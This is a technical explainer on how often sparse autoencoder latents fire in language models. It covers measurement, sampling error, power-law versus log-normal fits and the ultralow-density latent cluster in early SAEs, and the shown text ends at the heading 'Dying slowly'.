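# How Often Sparse Autoencoder Latents Fire in Language Models, and What the Distribution Shows

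## What is a latent's firing frequency, and how is it measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can inspect. Its hidden units are called latents. On any given token (a word or piece of a word), nearly all latents are zero. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is above zero. This fraction ranges from more than one in ten to less than one in ten million.

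That spread may reflect the model and the text it processes, with latents for common things firing more often than latents for rare ones. Or much of it may come from how the SAE was trained, in which case a different training recipe would give a different distribution from the same model.

### Superposition, and what an SAE does about it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes an activation vector of D numbers for each token. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), D is 768. Much interpretability work assumes that the model represents a property of the text, such as a token being in Arabic script or a clause being about music, as a direction in that D-dimensional space. A property together with its direction is called a feature.

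Only 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and a language model can presumably use many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features by using directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of such directions possible grows exponentially with the dimension. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the vector also extends slightly along the directions of others, as if they were faintly present too.

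Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how rare the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were never absent, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Two features that point in opposite directions are easy to tell apart by sign unless both are present at once. For independent features, this happens on 4% of inputs if each is absent 80% of the time, and on one token in a million if each is present on one token in a thousand.

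Language plausibly has such features, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, "most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features can share a neighbourhood of directions with little interference, while a frequent feature interferes with others on many inputs, so the same overlap does more harm. The hypothesis therefore requires most features to be rare, but it does not predict how rare they are or how their frequencies are distributed. The toy experiments mostly gave every feature the same sparsity, and the experimenters thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

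An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It has F latents, where F, the width, is usually much larger than D. Latent *i* has an encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which determine its activation on a vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The latent also has a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the SAE rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

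$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise a loss, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, in the form that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Other designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for instance, keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Some such constraint is necessary because, with F larger than D, infinitely many combinations of decoder directions would reproduce the same vector. But no term in the loss sets how often an individual latent should fire, so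 the frequencies are a result of training.

### Counting firings

To measure them, run the model and the SAE over N tokens of text and count:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the latent is active on token *t* and 0 otherwise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this definition but called the quantity "feature density", and many papers still use "density" to mean firing frequency.

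L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and it is the same count taken in a different order. Picture a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent, with a 1 wherever the latent fires. The column averages are the firing frequencies, and the row totals average to L0. Adding up the table by columns or by rows gives the same number, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i = L_0, \qquad \text{mean frequency} = \frac{L_0}{F}$$

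This holds whether or not the latents, or the tokens, are independent of one another.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. One has 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, so its mean firing frequency is 32/131,072, or 1 in 4,096. The contexts were 64 tokens long, so a latent fires on average once every 64 contexts.

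With TopK, the mean firing frequency always equals *k* divided by the number of latents, whatever the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that the average activation fraction in its SAE matched 32/4,096, about 0.0078. That match is a check on the code and gives no evidence about the speech model. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of 32,768 and 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with *k* at 50 in both, and found lower frequencies in the wider ones. The rule accounts for this shift, because the larger number of latents lowers the mean from about 15 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000.

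The rule doesn't determine how the total divides among the latents, and the mean can be a poor guide to that. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same four latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, active on roughly 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens. At those rates, the four would account for 1.25 of the 32 firings on an average token, as many as about 5,100 latents of average frequency. Latents that never fire lower the mean. Templeton and colleagues' widest SAE had about 34 million latents and an L0 under 300, so its mean frequency was below 9 in a million. But 65% of its latents were dead by the researchers' test, and excluding them raises the bound to about 26 in a million.

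Researchers plot a frequency histogram, which counts latents by the logarithm of their firing frequency. The typical latents of Bricken and colleagues had frequencies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which would all bunch up near zero on a linear axis. Zero has no logarithm, so the plot leaves out latents that never fired unless researchers add a separate bin for them.

Bricken and colleagues interpreted their histograms in both of these ways. They hypothesised that language models contain features over a wide range of frequencies, and that rarer features are harder for an SAE to discover because they appear less often in the training data. But they attributed one group of latents, with frequencies around 1 in 10 million, to the SAE's training rather than to the model.

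### What a finite sample can miss

The rare end of the histogram is also where counting is least reliable. Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability *p*, independently. Its chance of staying silent over N tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance (e^−1) of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. A common test classifies a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of that size, so the test would misclassify more than a third of latents with that true frequency. If a latent never fires in N tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true frequency is below about 3/N.

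Not everyone uses ten million tokens.

| Who applied the test | Tokens of silence required | Frequency with a 37% chance of failing | Frequency with a 5% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
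| Bricken and colleagues, during training | about 102 million | 1 in 102 million | 3 in 102 million |

A latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of failing the first test but almost no chance of failing the ten-million-token test, in which it should fire about 100 times. He et al. consider about 10% inactive latents satisfactory, and they acknowledge that this group mixes ultra-rare latents with possible training failures. Their 10% is not comparable with the 2%, 35% and 65% of latents that Templeton et al. found dead in autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents.

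The measured frequencies of latents that do fire are noisy. For a rare latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a count over $N$ tokens has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Gao and colleagues counted over 15 million tokens. In the 131,072-latent SAE, a latent of mean frequency would fire about 3,700 times in that sample, with an error under 2%. A latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens would fire 1.5 times on average, with an error of about 80%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used 100 million tokens for its TopK SAEs, which would raise the expected count for such a latent to ten and lower the error to about 30%. Reducing the error to 10% would take a billion tokens.

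Sampling noise can also create shapes in the plot that aren't in the true frequencies. If 1,000 latents all have a true frequency of exactly 1 in 10 million, and we count how often each fires over 10 million tokens, about 368 never fire, 368 fire once, 184 twice, 61 three times and 19 four or more times. Instead of a single spike, the plot shows separate bars at 1, 2 and 3 in 10 million, and it leaves out the roughly 368 latents that never fire.

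The dead-latent test can also change the distribution if it is used during training. Gao and colleagues gave an extra training signal to latents that had not fired for about ten million tokens, to try to make them fire again. They therefore describe 1 in 10 million as "in some sense the minimum density" for their SAEs, though they allow that the true minimum may be lower.

All of these figures understate the error, because tokens from one document resemble each other. Words show the same pattern. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) recounts Kenneth Church's finding from 2000 that a topical word with probability *p* of appearing once in a text has a probability of about *p*/2 of appearing twice, where independence would give *p*². For *p* = 1 in 100, that is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015)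 found that this burstiness is generally stronger for rarer words. If the same is true of latents, the error is worst for rare latents, which already have the fewest firings in the sample.

There is direct evidence that latents fire in runs. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how many consecutive tokens a latent stays active in five language models. The runs mostly lengthen in deeper layers. Most of that lengthening disappeared when they shuffled the token positions within each sequence, which changes the order but not any latent's firing frequency. Standard SAEs encode each token separately, so the runs must come from the model's activation vectors. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent fires, later activation vectors remain displaced along its decoder direction. The displacement fades more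 slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents, so some of the dependence between tokens spans whole documents.

Suppose, for illustration, that a latent fires in bursts of five, with each burst in a different document. At a frequency of 1 in 10 million, a sample of 10 million tokens then contains 0.2 bursts on average, and the chance of recording no firings rises from 37% for independent firings to about 82%. The estimated frequency is still right on average, because each burst in a sample adds five firings to the count, but any single estimate is much noisier.

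The number of documents can thus matter more than the number of tokens. He and colleagues cut their documents off at 1,024 tokens, so 10 million tokens could come from fewer than 10,000 documents. Both they and Bricken and colleagues shuffle tokens before training, which makes the training batches more varied but doesn't improve the firing count, since that is the same in any order. Taking fewer tokens from each document does help. For their visualisations, Bricken and colleagues took ten tokens from each of ten million contexts, for a total of 100 million tokens.

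A latent's measured frequency applies only to the text it was measured on, even if the count is exact. When He and colleagues ran their SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55, so by the sum rule the mean frequency rose by 10%.

### Why any activation above zero counts

The definition treats activations of 0.01 and 15 alike because zero is the only threshold that does not depend on the activations' scale. If a latent's encoder weights and bias are doubled and its decoder vector is halved, the reconstruction stays the same but every nonzero activation doubles. This would change the frequency measured with a threshold of 1, but not with a threshold of zero. A latent also contributes nothing to the reconstruction when its activation is zero, and counting every activation above zero makes the frequencies sum to L0.

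Counting every nonzero activation includes weak ones, which often mean something different from strong ones, or nothing recognisable. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic accounts for 25% of the tokens where the latent is barely active and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Counting only activations above 5 would give a lower frequency, but nearly all the tokens counted would be Arabic.

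Raising the threshold for every latent would move each one left in the histogram by an amount that depends on how much of its activity is weak. Latents that never reach the new threshold would leave the plot, so the histogram's shape would change as well as its position. For example, one of the four very frequent GPT-2 latents is active on about 30% of tokens, but its characteristic activation, between 14.6 and 14.8, occurs only on the first token of a context. Its other activations are mostly much weaker, and Gao and colleagues could not interpret them. With contexts of 64 tokens, a threshold just under 14.6 would cut this latent's frequency from 30% to at most about 1.6%.

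Many SAEs have a built-in threshold. TopK in effect sets small activations to zero, and He and colleagues, after training with TopK, switched to a fixed cutoff at which 50 latents are active on average. A frequency of 1 in 1,000 means something different for such an SAE than for a plain ReLU one, even if both count any activation above zero as firing. One cutoff also may not suit every latent in an SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues from experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B that there is probably a range of L0 in which some latents fire more than they ideally should and others fire less.

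## What shape does the distribution have, and is it a power law?

The firing frequencies of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs are roughly log-normal, meaning that they form a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Gao and colleagues saw only one hump, without the second one that appears in Anthropic's 2023 histograms.

Other researchers describe a power law. Rank the latents from most to least frequent, and let $p(r)$ be the firing frequency of the latent at rank $r$. A power law has the form

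$$p(r) = C\,r^{-s}$$

A power law with exponent −*s* is a straight line with slope −*s* on a rank-frequency plot with logarithmic axes. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law with *s* near 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained three TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents and *k* at 64, 128 and 256. They counted firings over 100,000 tokens and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. The slopes were between −1.00 and −1.20. R², the share of the variation in log frequency that the line accounts for, was between 0.868 and 0.887. The rarest latents fell well below the line.

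In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) fitted a power law closely related to Zipf's law to the SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released. The fit had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. A bell curve has also been published for the same family of SAEs.

### Turning a rank plot into a histogram

The two descriptions disagree about rare latents. Under a power law, the number of latents with a frequency above $p$ is

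$$N(>p) = (C/p)^{1/s}$$

When $p$ falls tenfold, this number grows by a factor of $10^{1/s}$. With $s = 1$, each tenfold band of frequency holds ten times as many latents as the band above it. With $s = 1.2$, the factor is about 7. The histogram's bars keep rising toward the rare end until there are no more latents in the dictionary, whereas a bell curve falls again on the rare side.

The table shows both shapes for a dictionary with 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. The log-normal column uses an illustrative spread, in which one standard deviation is a factor of ten in frequency. With that spread, the sum rule gives a median frequency of about 1 in 58,000 tokens.

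| Firing frequency | Latents under a power law with *s* = 1 | Latents under a log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 in 10 | 26 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 230 | 360 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 23,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 105,000 | 49,000 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 39,000 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 13,000 |
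| below 1 in 10 million | 0 | 1,700 |

The columns differ by a factor of about two down to a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and by much more below that. The power law has no latents rarer than about 1 in 51,000, whereas the log-normal has about 53,000 latents rarer than 1 in 100,000.

### Why a log-normal can look straight

The log-normal from the table is nearly straight in the middle when drawn as a rank plot. A least-squares line through ranks 100 to 20,000 has a slope of about −1.05 and an R² of about 0.99. Ayonrinde's R² over the same ranks is barely higher, at 0.996, and comes from a curve with an extra adjustable parameter. A high R² in the middle of the plot is therefore weak evidence for a power law.

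The log-normal's slope steepens slowly at first. It averages −0.74 between ranks 100 and 1,000, −1.0 between 1,000 and 10,000, and −2.1 between 10,000 and 100,000. The frequency then drops by a factor of nearly 50 between ranks 100,000 and 130,000. Peter and Søgaard also describe a roughly straight middle with a sharp fall in the tail, so their plots are compatible with Gao and colleagues' histogram.

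A bending curve would also help explain why fitted exponents disagree. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) measured slopes in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. Rank 10,000 is 61% of the way down the smaller dictionary but only 31% of the way down the larger one. If both had the same log-normal spread, the larger one would have a shallower slope because the measured range would end before the steep part of its curve. Its slope would be 0.80 times that of the smaller one, and the measured ratio is 0.77. A standard deviation of about 0.5 in base-10 log units fits both SAEs. The two slopes therefore don't require different power laws, though they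 can't establish a log-normal, especially if the SAEs also differ in L0 or in their number of dead latents.

Michaud and colleagues used the slope to estimate α in their theory of how SAEs improve with width, which assumes that the frequencies of the model's features fall as $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$. They inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from the measured slopes, provided that latents correspond one-to-one to features. This seems to be a mistake, because by their own definition slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give α values of −0.43 and −0.26.

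The sign of α matters because, when it is negative, the frequencies add up to an ever larger total as the list of features gets longer, so an unlimited list would mean infinitely many active features on each token. A line that shallow therefore has to steepen somewhere. Michaud and colleagues discuss α cautiously, "assuming it's even a power law", and list several ways in which latents could fail to match features.

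### The most frequent latents

At the other end of the plot, arithmetic rules out an exact Zipf's law. The frequencies must sum to L0, so for 131,072 latents with 32 active on each token,

$$C\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{131{,}072}\right) = 32$$

The bracket is about 12.36, so *C* is about 2.6. Under the power law, the most frequent latent would fire 2.6 times per token and the second 1.3 times. A latent can fire at most once per token, so the top of the curve must be flatter than the power law.

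Word frequencies don't run into this limit because each position in a text holds only one word. The frequencies therefore sum to 1, and under Zipf's law the top word in a vocabulary of the same size would take about 8% of positions. For latents, the firing rate that Zipf's law requires of the top latent rises with the number active at once. In Peter and Søgaard's widest SAE, with 256 active, an exact Zipf's law would need the top latent to fire about 22 times per token.

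The usual repair is a formula from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, which *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) uses for the words that language models produce:

$$p(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

The offset *q* flattens the top of the curve and makes little difference once the rank is much larger than *q*. Ayonrinde fitted this curve. For GPT-2-sized activations, the exponent was about 1.0 and the offset about 6.8, compared with 1 and 2.7 for written English.

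With those values, 131,072 latents and 32 active per token, the top four latents should fire on 42%, 37%, 33% and 30% of tokens. Gao and colleagues' four recurring latents fire on roughly 40%, 35%, 30% and 20%. The agreement is good, though Ayonrinde fitted the curve to SAEs from the same release. An offset of about 2 would bring the top latent's predicted rate below one firing per token, so that limit explains only part of the flattening.

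However, the head of the distribution isn't evidence for a power law over a log-normal. The log-normal in the table gives firing rates of about 36%, 26%, 21% and 18% for the top four latents, without an offset.

### Is the fall in the tail real?

Peter and Søgaard measured firing frequencies on 100,000 tokens, which is a small sample for rare latents. But their three SAEs are not very sparse. The mean firing frequency in each is 1 in 256, so a latent fires about 390 times in the sample on average.

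If the frequencies followed an exact power law down to the last latent, the rarest latent would still fire, depending on the width, about 33 to 38 times in 100,000 tokens at a slope of −1.0 and about 8 to 12 times at a slope of −1.2. Even a latent with eight expected firings has only a 0.03% chance of never firing in the sample, if its firings are independent. If the most frequent latents fired less often than the power law predicts, the rarest latent would fire even more, because the other latents would have to make up the difference.

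Firings are not independent, though. Peter and Søgaard took activations from roughly the first 512 positions of each context, so 100,000 tokens could come from as few as 200 contexts. If a latent fires in bursts of ten, ten expected firings amount to one expected burst, and the chance of recording none is 37%. With 35 expected firings, that chance is about 3%, and the typical error in the measured frequency is more than half its value. Bursts could therefore produce some of the fall, and more of it if the true slope is steep.

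Larger samples suggest that limited sampling doesn't produce all of the shortfall. Under the exact power law in the table, the rarest latent would fire about 300 times in Gao and colleagues' 15 million tokens, yet their histogram still falls off toward the rare end. Ayonrinde, who describes counting over 100 million tokens, also found a considerable shortfall beyond rank 20,000. At least in the GPT-2 SAEs, many latents do fire less often than the power law predicts.

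Ayonrinde attributes the shortfall to a flaw in training, in which a latent that rarely fires receives few updates, becomes less useful, and fires even less until it dies. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter of the dictionary and fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts. An extra loss term then trains these latents to help reconstruct what the SAE missed.

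This diagnosis assumes that even the rarest latents in a healthy dictionary would follow the curve. If the true distribution is log-normal, they would fire less often than the curve predicts even in a healthy dictionary. In the table's log-normal, every latent in the rarest quarter would count as dying by Ayonrinde's definition, because even the most frequent of them fires about a ninth as often as the curve predicts.

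### What a sound fit would need

Fitting a straight line to a rank plot is a poor test for a power law. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 90% of the points lie in the last tenfold range of rank, so they dominate an ordinary least-squares fit. Sorting also forces each point to lie at or below the one before it, so neighbouring points are not independent, and a straight line will account for much of the variation in any sorted list.

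A straight line fitted to all the ranks of a perfect log-normal on a log-log plot has an R² of about 0.82, whatever the spread. Peter and Søgaard's values of 0.868 to 0.887 are somewhat higher, but not by enough to settle whether the distribution is a power law.

R² can also fail to reveal a power law that is there. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of a latent's importance, defined as its average squared activation, looks more like a Laplace distribution. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and exponential sides, so the more important half of the latents would follow an exact power law. Yet a line fitted through all the ranks of such a distribution has an R² of about 0.81, nearly the same as for a log-normal. Peter and Søgaard's fits to squared activation had R² values between 0.741 and 0.857.

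A better method starts with a lower cutoff, $p_{\min}$, and uses only the *n* latents above it. If these follow a power law, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the exponent, meaning the value that makes the observed frequencies most probable, is an average:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{p_{\min}}$$

The standard error of the estimated exponent $\hat{s}$ is about $\hat{s}/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents above the cutoff. With 5,000 such latents, that is 1.4% of the exponent, if the latents can be treated as independent draws. The cutoff should also be chosen from the data, by trying many values and keeping the one at which the fitted distribution is closest to the observed one.

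The next step is to fit a log-normal to the same latents, with the same cutoff, and compare the likelihoods. A power law is the better description only if its likelihood is higher by more than chance would produce. Often the difference will be too small to choose between them, because the two shapes are so similar over a limited range.

A distribution fitted to SAE firing frequencies must stop at one firing per token, or the most frequent latents will distort the result. The lower cutoff should be high enough that every latent above it has hundreds of firings, and uncertainty estimates should come from resampling whole documents rather than tokens.

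None of the published statistics is a test of a power law against a log-normal. Peter and Søgaard report slopes and R² from regression on logarithms, Ayonrinde reports R² for a fitted curve, and Michaud and colleagues report slopes between two chosen ranks.

The power law has become a working assumption. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations, gives its features power-law firing probabilities by default and cites Ayonrinde as one reason. Users can choose another distribution, but with the default, a power law among the latents would partly reflect the one built into the data.

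### Text retrievers and images

In 2026, two groups applied BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, to SAE latents, treating the latents as if they were words. BM25 gives more weight to words that occur in few documents and suits the uneven frequencies of natural language, so both groups had a practical reason to care about the shape of the distribution of how often latents fire.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on models that match search queries to passages. For one of these models, they plotted latent frequencies over MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. They describe the distribution as Zipfian, but not a perfect fit. The curve starts with a pronounced group of saturated latents, then falls less steeply than the curve for words.

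If frequency here means the share of passages that contain a latent, as it does in BM25, it should saturate for latents that fire often. In a passage of 100 tokens, a latent that fires independently on 5% of tokens appears at least once 99.4% of the time. Latents that fire on 5%, 20% and 40% of tokens would therefore all have frequencies near 100%. Very rare latents keep their relative frequencies, because they seldom fire twice in the same passage.

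The curve is steeper for images than for words. Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, trained an SAE with 18,432 latents on a vision model that divides each image into 729 patches. For each of seven image collections, including birds, cars, food and textures, they fitted a power law to the share of images in which each latent appears. The exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32, with R² between 0.917 and 0.973.

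These figures differ from firing frequencies in language models because Han and colleagues kept only the 16 latents with the largest total activation in each image, while about 3,100 are active somewhere in a typical image. A latent that responds to a small detail will rarely be among the 16, which probably steepens the curve. Between 527 and 3,240 latents remained in each collection.

The limit on the head also applies here, because the shares must sum to 16. Under an exact power law with exponent 1.20, the top latent would have to appear in at least 3.5 times as many images as there are. With exponent 2.32, it would have to appear in about 11 times as many.

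Han and colleagues trained their SAE once, on the general image collection ImageNet, and applied it to all seven collections with the same vision model and filter, so the variation in exponent from 1.20 to 2.32 must come from the images. An exponent therefore depends on the data and the counting rule as well as the dictionary. Exponents of 0.57 to 0.74 for Gemma Scope, about 1 for GPT-2 and up to 2.32 for images do not suggest a universal constant.

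### What would cause a power law?

Confirming a power law would not establish its cause. Mandelbrot derived his formula by assuming efficient communication. Suppose that the word of rank *r* has a code of length roughly $\ln(r+q)$, and that a speaker wants the most varied vocabulary possible for a given average code length. The frequencies that maximise entropy, the standard measure of variety, are then proportional to $e^{-s\ln(r+q)}$, which equals $(r+q)^{-s}$. This result depends on code length growing logarithmically with rank. Under TopK, every active latent uses one of the *k* places whether it is common or rare, so the derivation doesn't carry over to SAEs.

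*On Extending NLP Techniques from the Categorical to the Latent Space* (2020) discusses the proposal that Zipf's law also appears when several groups with narrower ranges of frequency are mixed. Most parts of speech don't follow the law on their own, although the text as a whole does. SAE dictionaries also mix different kinds of latents. With the help of a language model, Clavié and colleagues classed about a third of their latents as responding to particular words, a tenth to narrow concepts, and most of the rest to broad topics. Plotting the frequencies of each class separately would show whether mixing matters here. A log-normal distribution has an equally generic origin, since it arises whenever many independent factors multiply together.

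Ayonrinde suggests that latents that happen to fire often early in training receive more updates, become more useful, and so fire more. Ayonrinde also trained SAEs in which each latent fires on a fixed number of tokens per batch, with those numbers either all equal or following the fitted curve. The SAEs that followed the curve did more than 10% better on a measure of how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. This is good evidence against equal frequencies, but a log-normal distribution might have done just as well.

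Ayonrinde also plotted the frequencies before training the SAE. They already followed a Zipf curve down to about rank 3,000, compared with about rank 24,000 after training. Some of the unevenness therefore exists before the SAE has learned anything. It could still come from the language model, because even untrained latents respond to the model's activations.

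## What was the cluster of almost silent latents in early autoencoders?

Many of the histograms of firing frequency that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 have two humps. In their A/16 SAE, one peaks at about 1 in 100,000 and the other at about 1 in 10 million. They named the rarer group the ultralow density cluster. Almost none of its latents seemed interpretable to them, while almost all of those in the more frequent group did, though they call this an anecdotal impression and give no scores for it.

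The language model was very small, with a single layer. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of its MLP, a block of 512 neurons that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero (ReLU). The SAEs also had ReLU latents, with an L1 penalty on the latents' activations to encourage sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues wanted each latent to be either meaningful or completely dead, but the latents in this cluster were neither. They reset any latent that had been silent for about 102 million tokens, but this remedy for dead latents missed the cluster. A latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens fires about ten times in that span on average. If its firings are independent, it has only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of staying silent for the whole span and being reset.

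### Telling the two groups apart

In small experiments, frequency alone often separated the groups perfectly. In SAEs with many latents and a strong penalty, the humps overlapped, so Bricken and colleagues also measured each latent's encoder bias $b_i$ and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions, $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$.

The dot product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ shows whether a latent reconstructs what it detects. If an activation vector contains a feature of strength *a* along the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the feature raises the latent's input by $a\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$. For the latent to add roughly *a* back along the same direction, the dot product has to be close to 1. If it is close to zero, what the latent adds to the reconstruction has little to do with what made it fire.

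In the published plot, the dot products of the frequent latents are close to 1. The rare latents have dot products spread widely on both sides of zero and strongly negative biases, which keep them silent on nearly every token. Bricken and colleagues also found that longer training silenced more of the rare latents completely. They concluded that the cluster appears to be an artifact of training the SAE rather than a property of the language model, but they did not know what produced it.

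They suspected that the cluster might partly explain an earlier puzzle. Huben (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, had compared SAEs of different widths trained on the same small model. For each decoder direction in one SAE, Huben found the most similar direction in a larger one. The cosine similarities had two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. The lower peak matched what random vectors give, since in this model's 128 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 8,192 others typically has a cosine of about 0.32.

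More than 90% of the latents in Huben's 256-latent dictionary had a close match in a larger dictionary, but fewer than 25% of those in the 4,096-latent dictionary did. If the unmatched latents are the almost silent ones, their decoder directions should look random. But Huben did not measure how often the latents fired, and noted that an unmatched latent could also be a meaningful one that the larger dictionary had missed.

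### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda examined the latents in this cluster in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on another one-layer model, whose MLP has 2,048 neurons. These neurons use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that can output slightly negative values.

No latent was dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens and formed a clearly separate hump in the distribution of firing rates. In Anthropic's A/1, the 4,096-latent SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were in the cluster. Both dictionaries have eight latents per neuron, so relative width doesn't explain the difference in cluster size.

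Nanda suspected that the resets caused the cluster. Bricken and colleagues pointed each reset latent at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, whereas Nanda gave it new random weights. Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, compared the two methods on the same language model, and random weights did much worse. This supports Nanda's guess, but Conmy measured reconstruction and L0, not the size of the cluster.

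The latents in the two clusters also fire at very different frequencies. By the end of training, most of Nanda's rare latents fired on between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens. That is hundreds of times as often as the latents in A/16's cluster, and more often than those at the peak of A/16's interpretable group. So no fixed frequency can identify such a cluster in every SAE.

Encoder directions do distinguish the cluster, since Nanda found that nearly all the rare latents had almost the same one. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average encoder direction was above 0.95, whereas two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Latents with the same encoder direction respond to the same quantity and differ mainly in how much of it they need before they fire. By the sum rule, these roughly 9,800 latents together produced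 between 0.3 and 1 firing per token on average, but on one token that Nanda found, 95% of them fired.

The decoder directions of these latents had very little in common. It would be odd for thousands of latents to detect the same feature but each add a different direction to the reconstruction.

The rare latents also contributed little to the reconstruction. Nanda replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the language model's predictive performance remained, on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them unchanged. Removing the rare latents, which made up 60% of the dictionary, lowered the score only from 92% to 91%. That widened the gap to 100% by about an eighth, so the latents may not have been entirely useless.

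Nanda then trained a second SAE on the same model from a different random seed. It also had a cluster, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something about the language model and was not just an artifact of the SAE.

But Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. The texts that activated it most had no obvious pattern, and edits that barely changed their meaning lowered the activation. The direction was spread over many neurons. It did not match the MLP's average activation or the main directions in which activations varied, and it did not simply track large activations.

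Nanda also tried to remove the cluster by training an SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the shared direction, but it formed a new cluster around a different direction.

### Dying slowly

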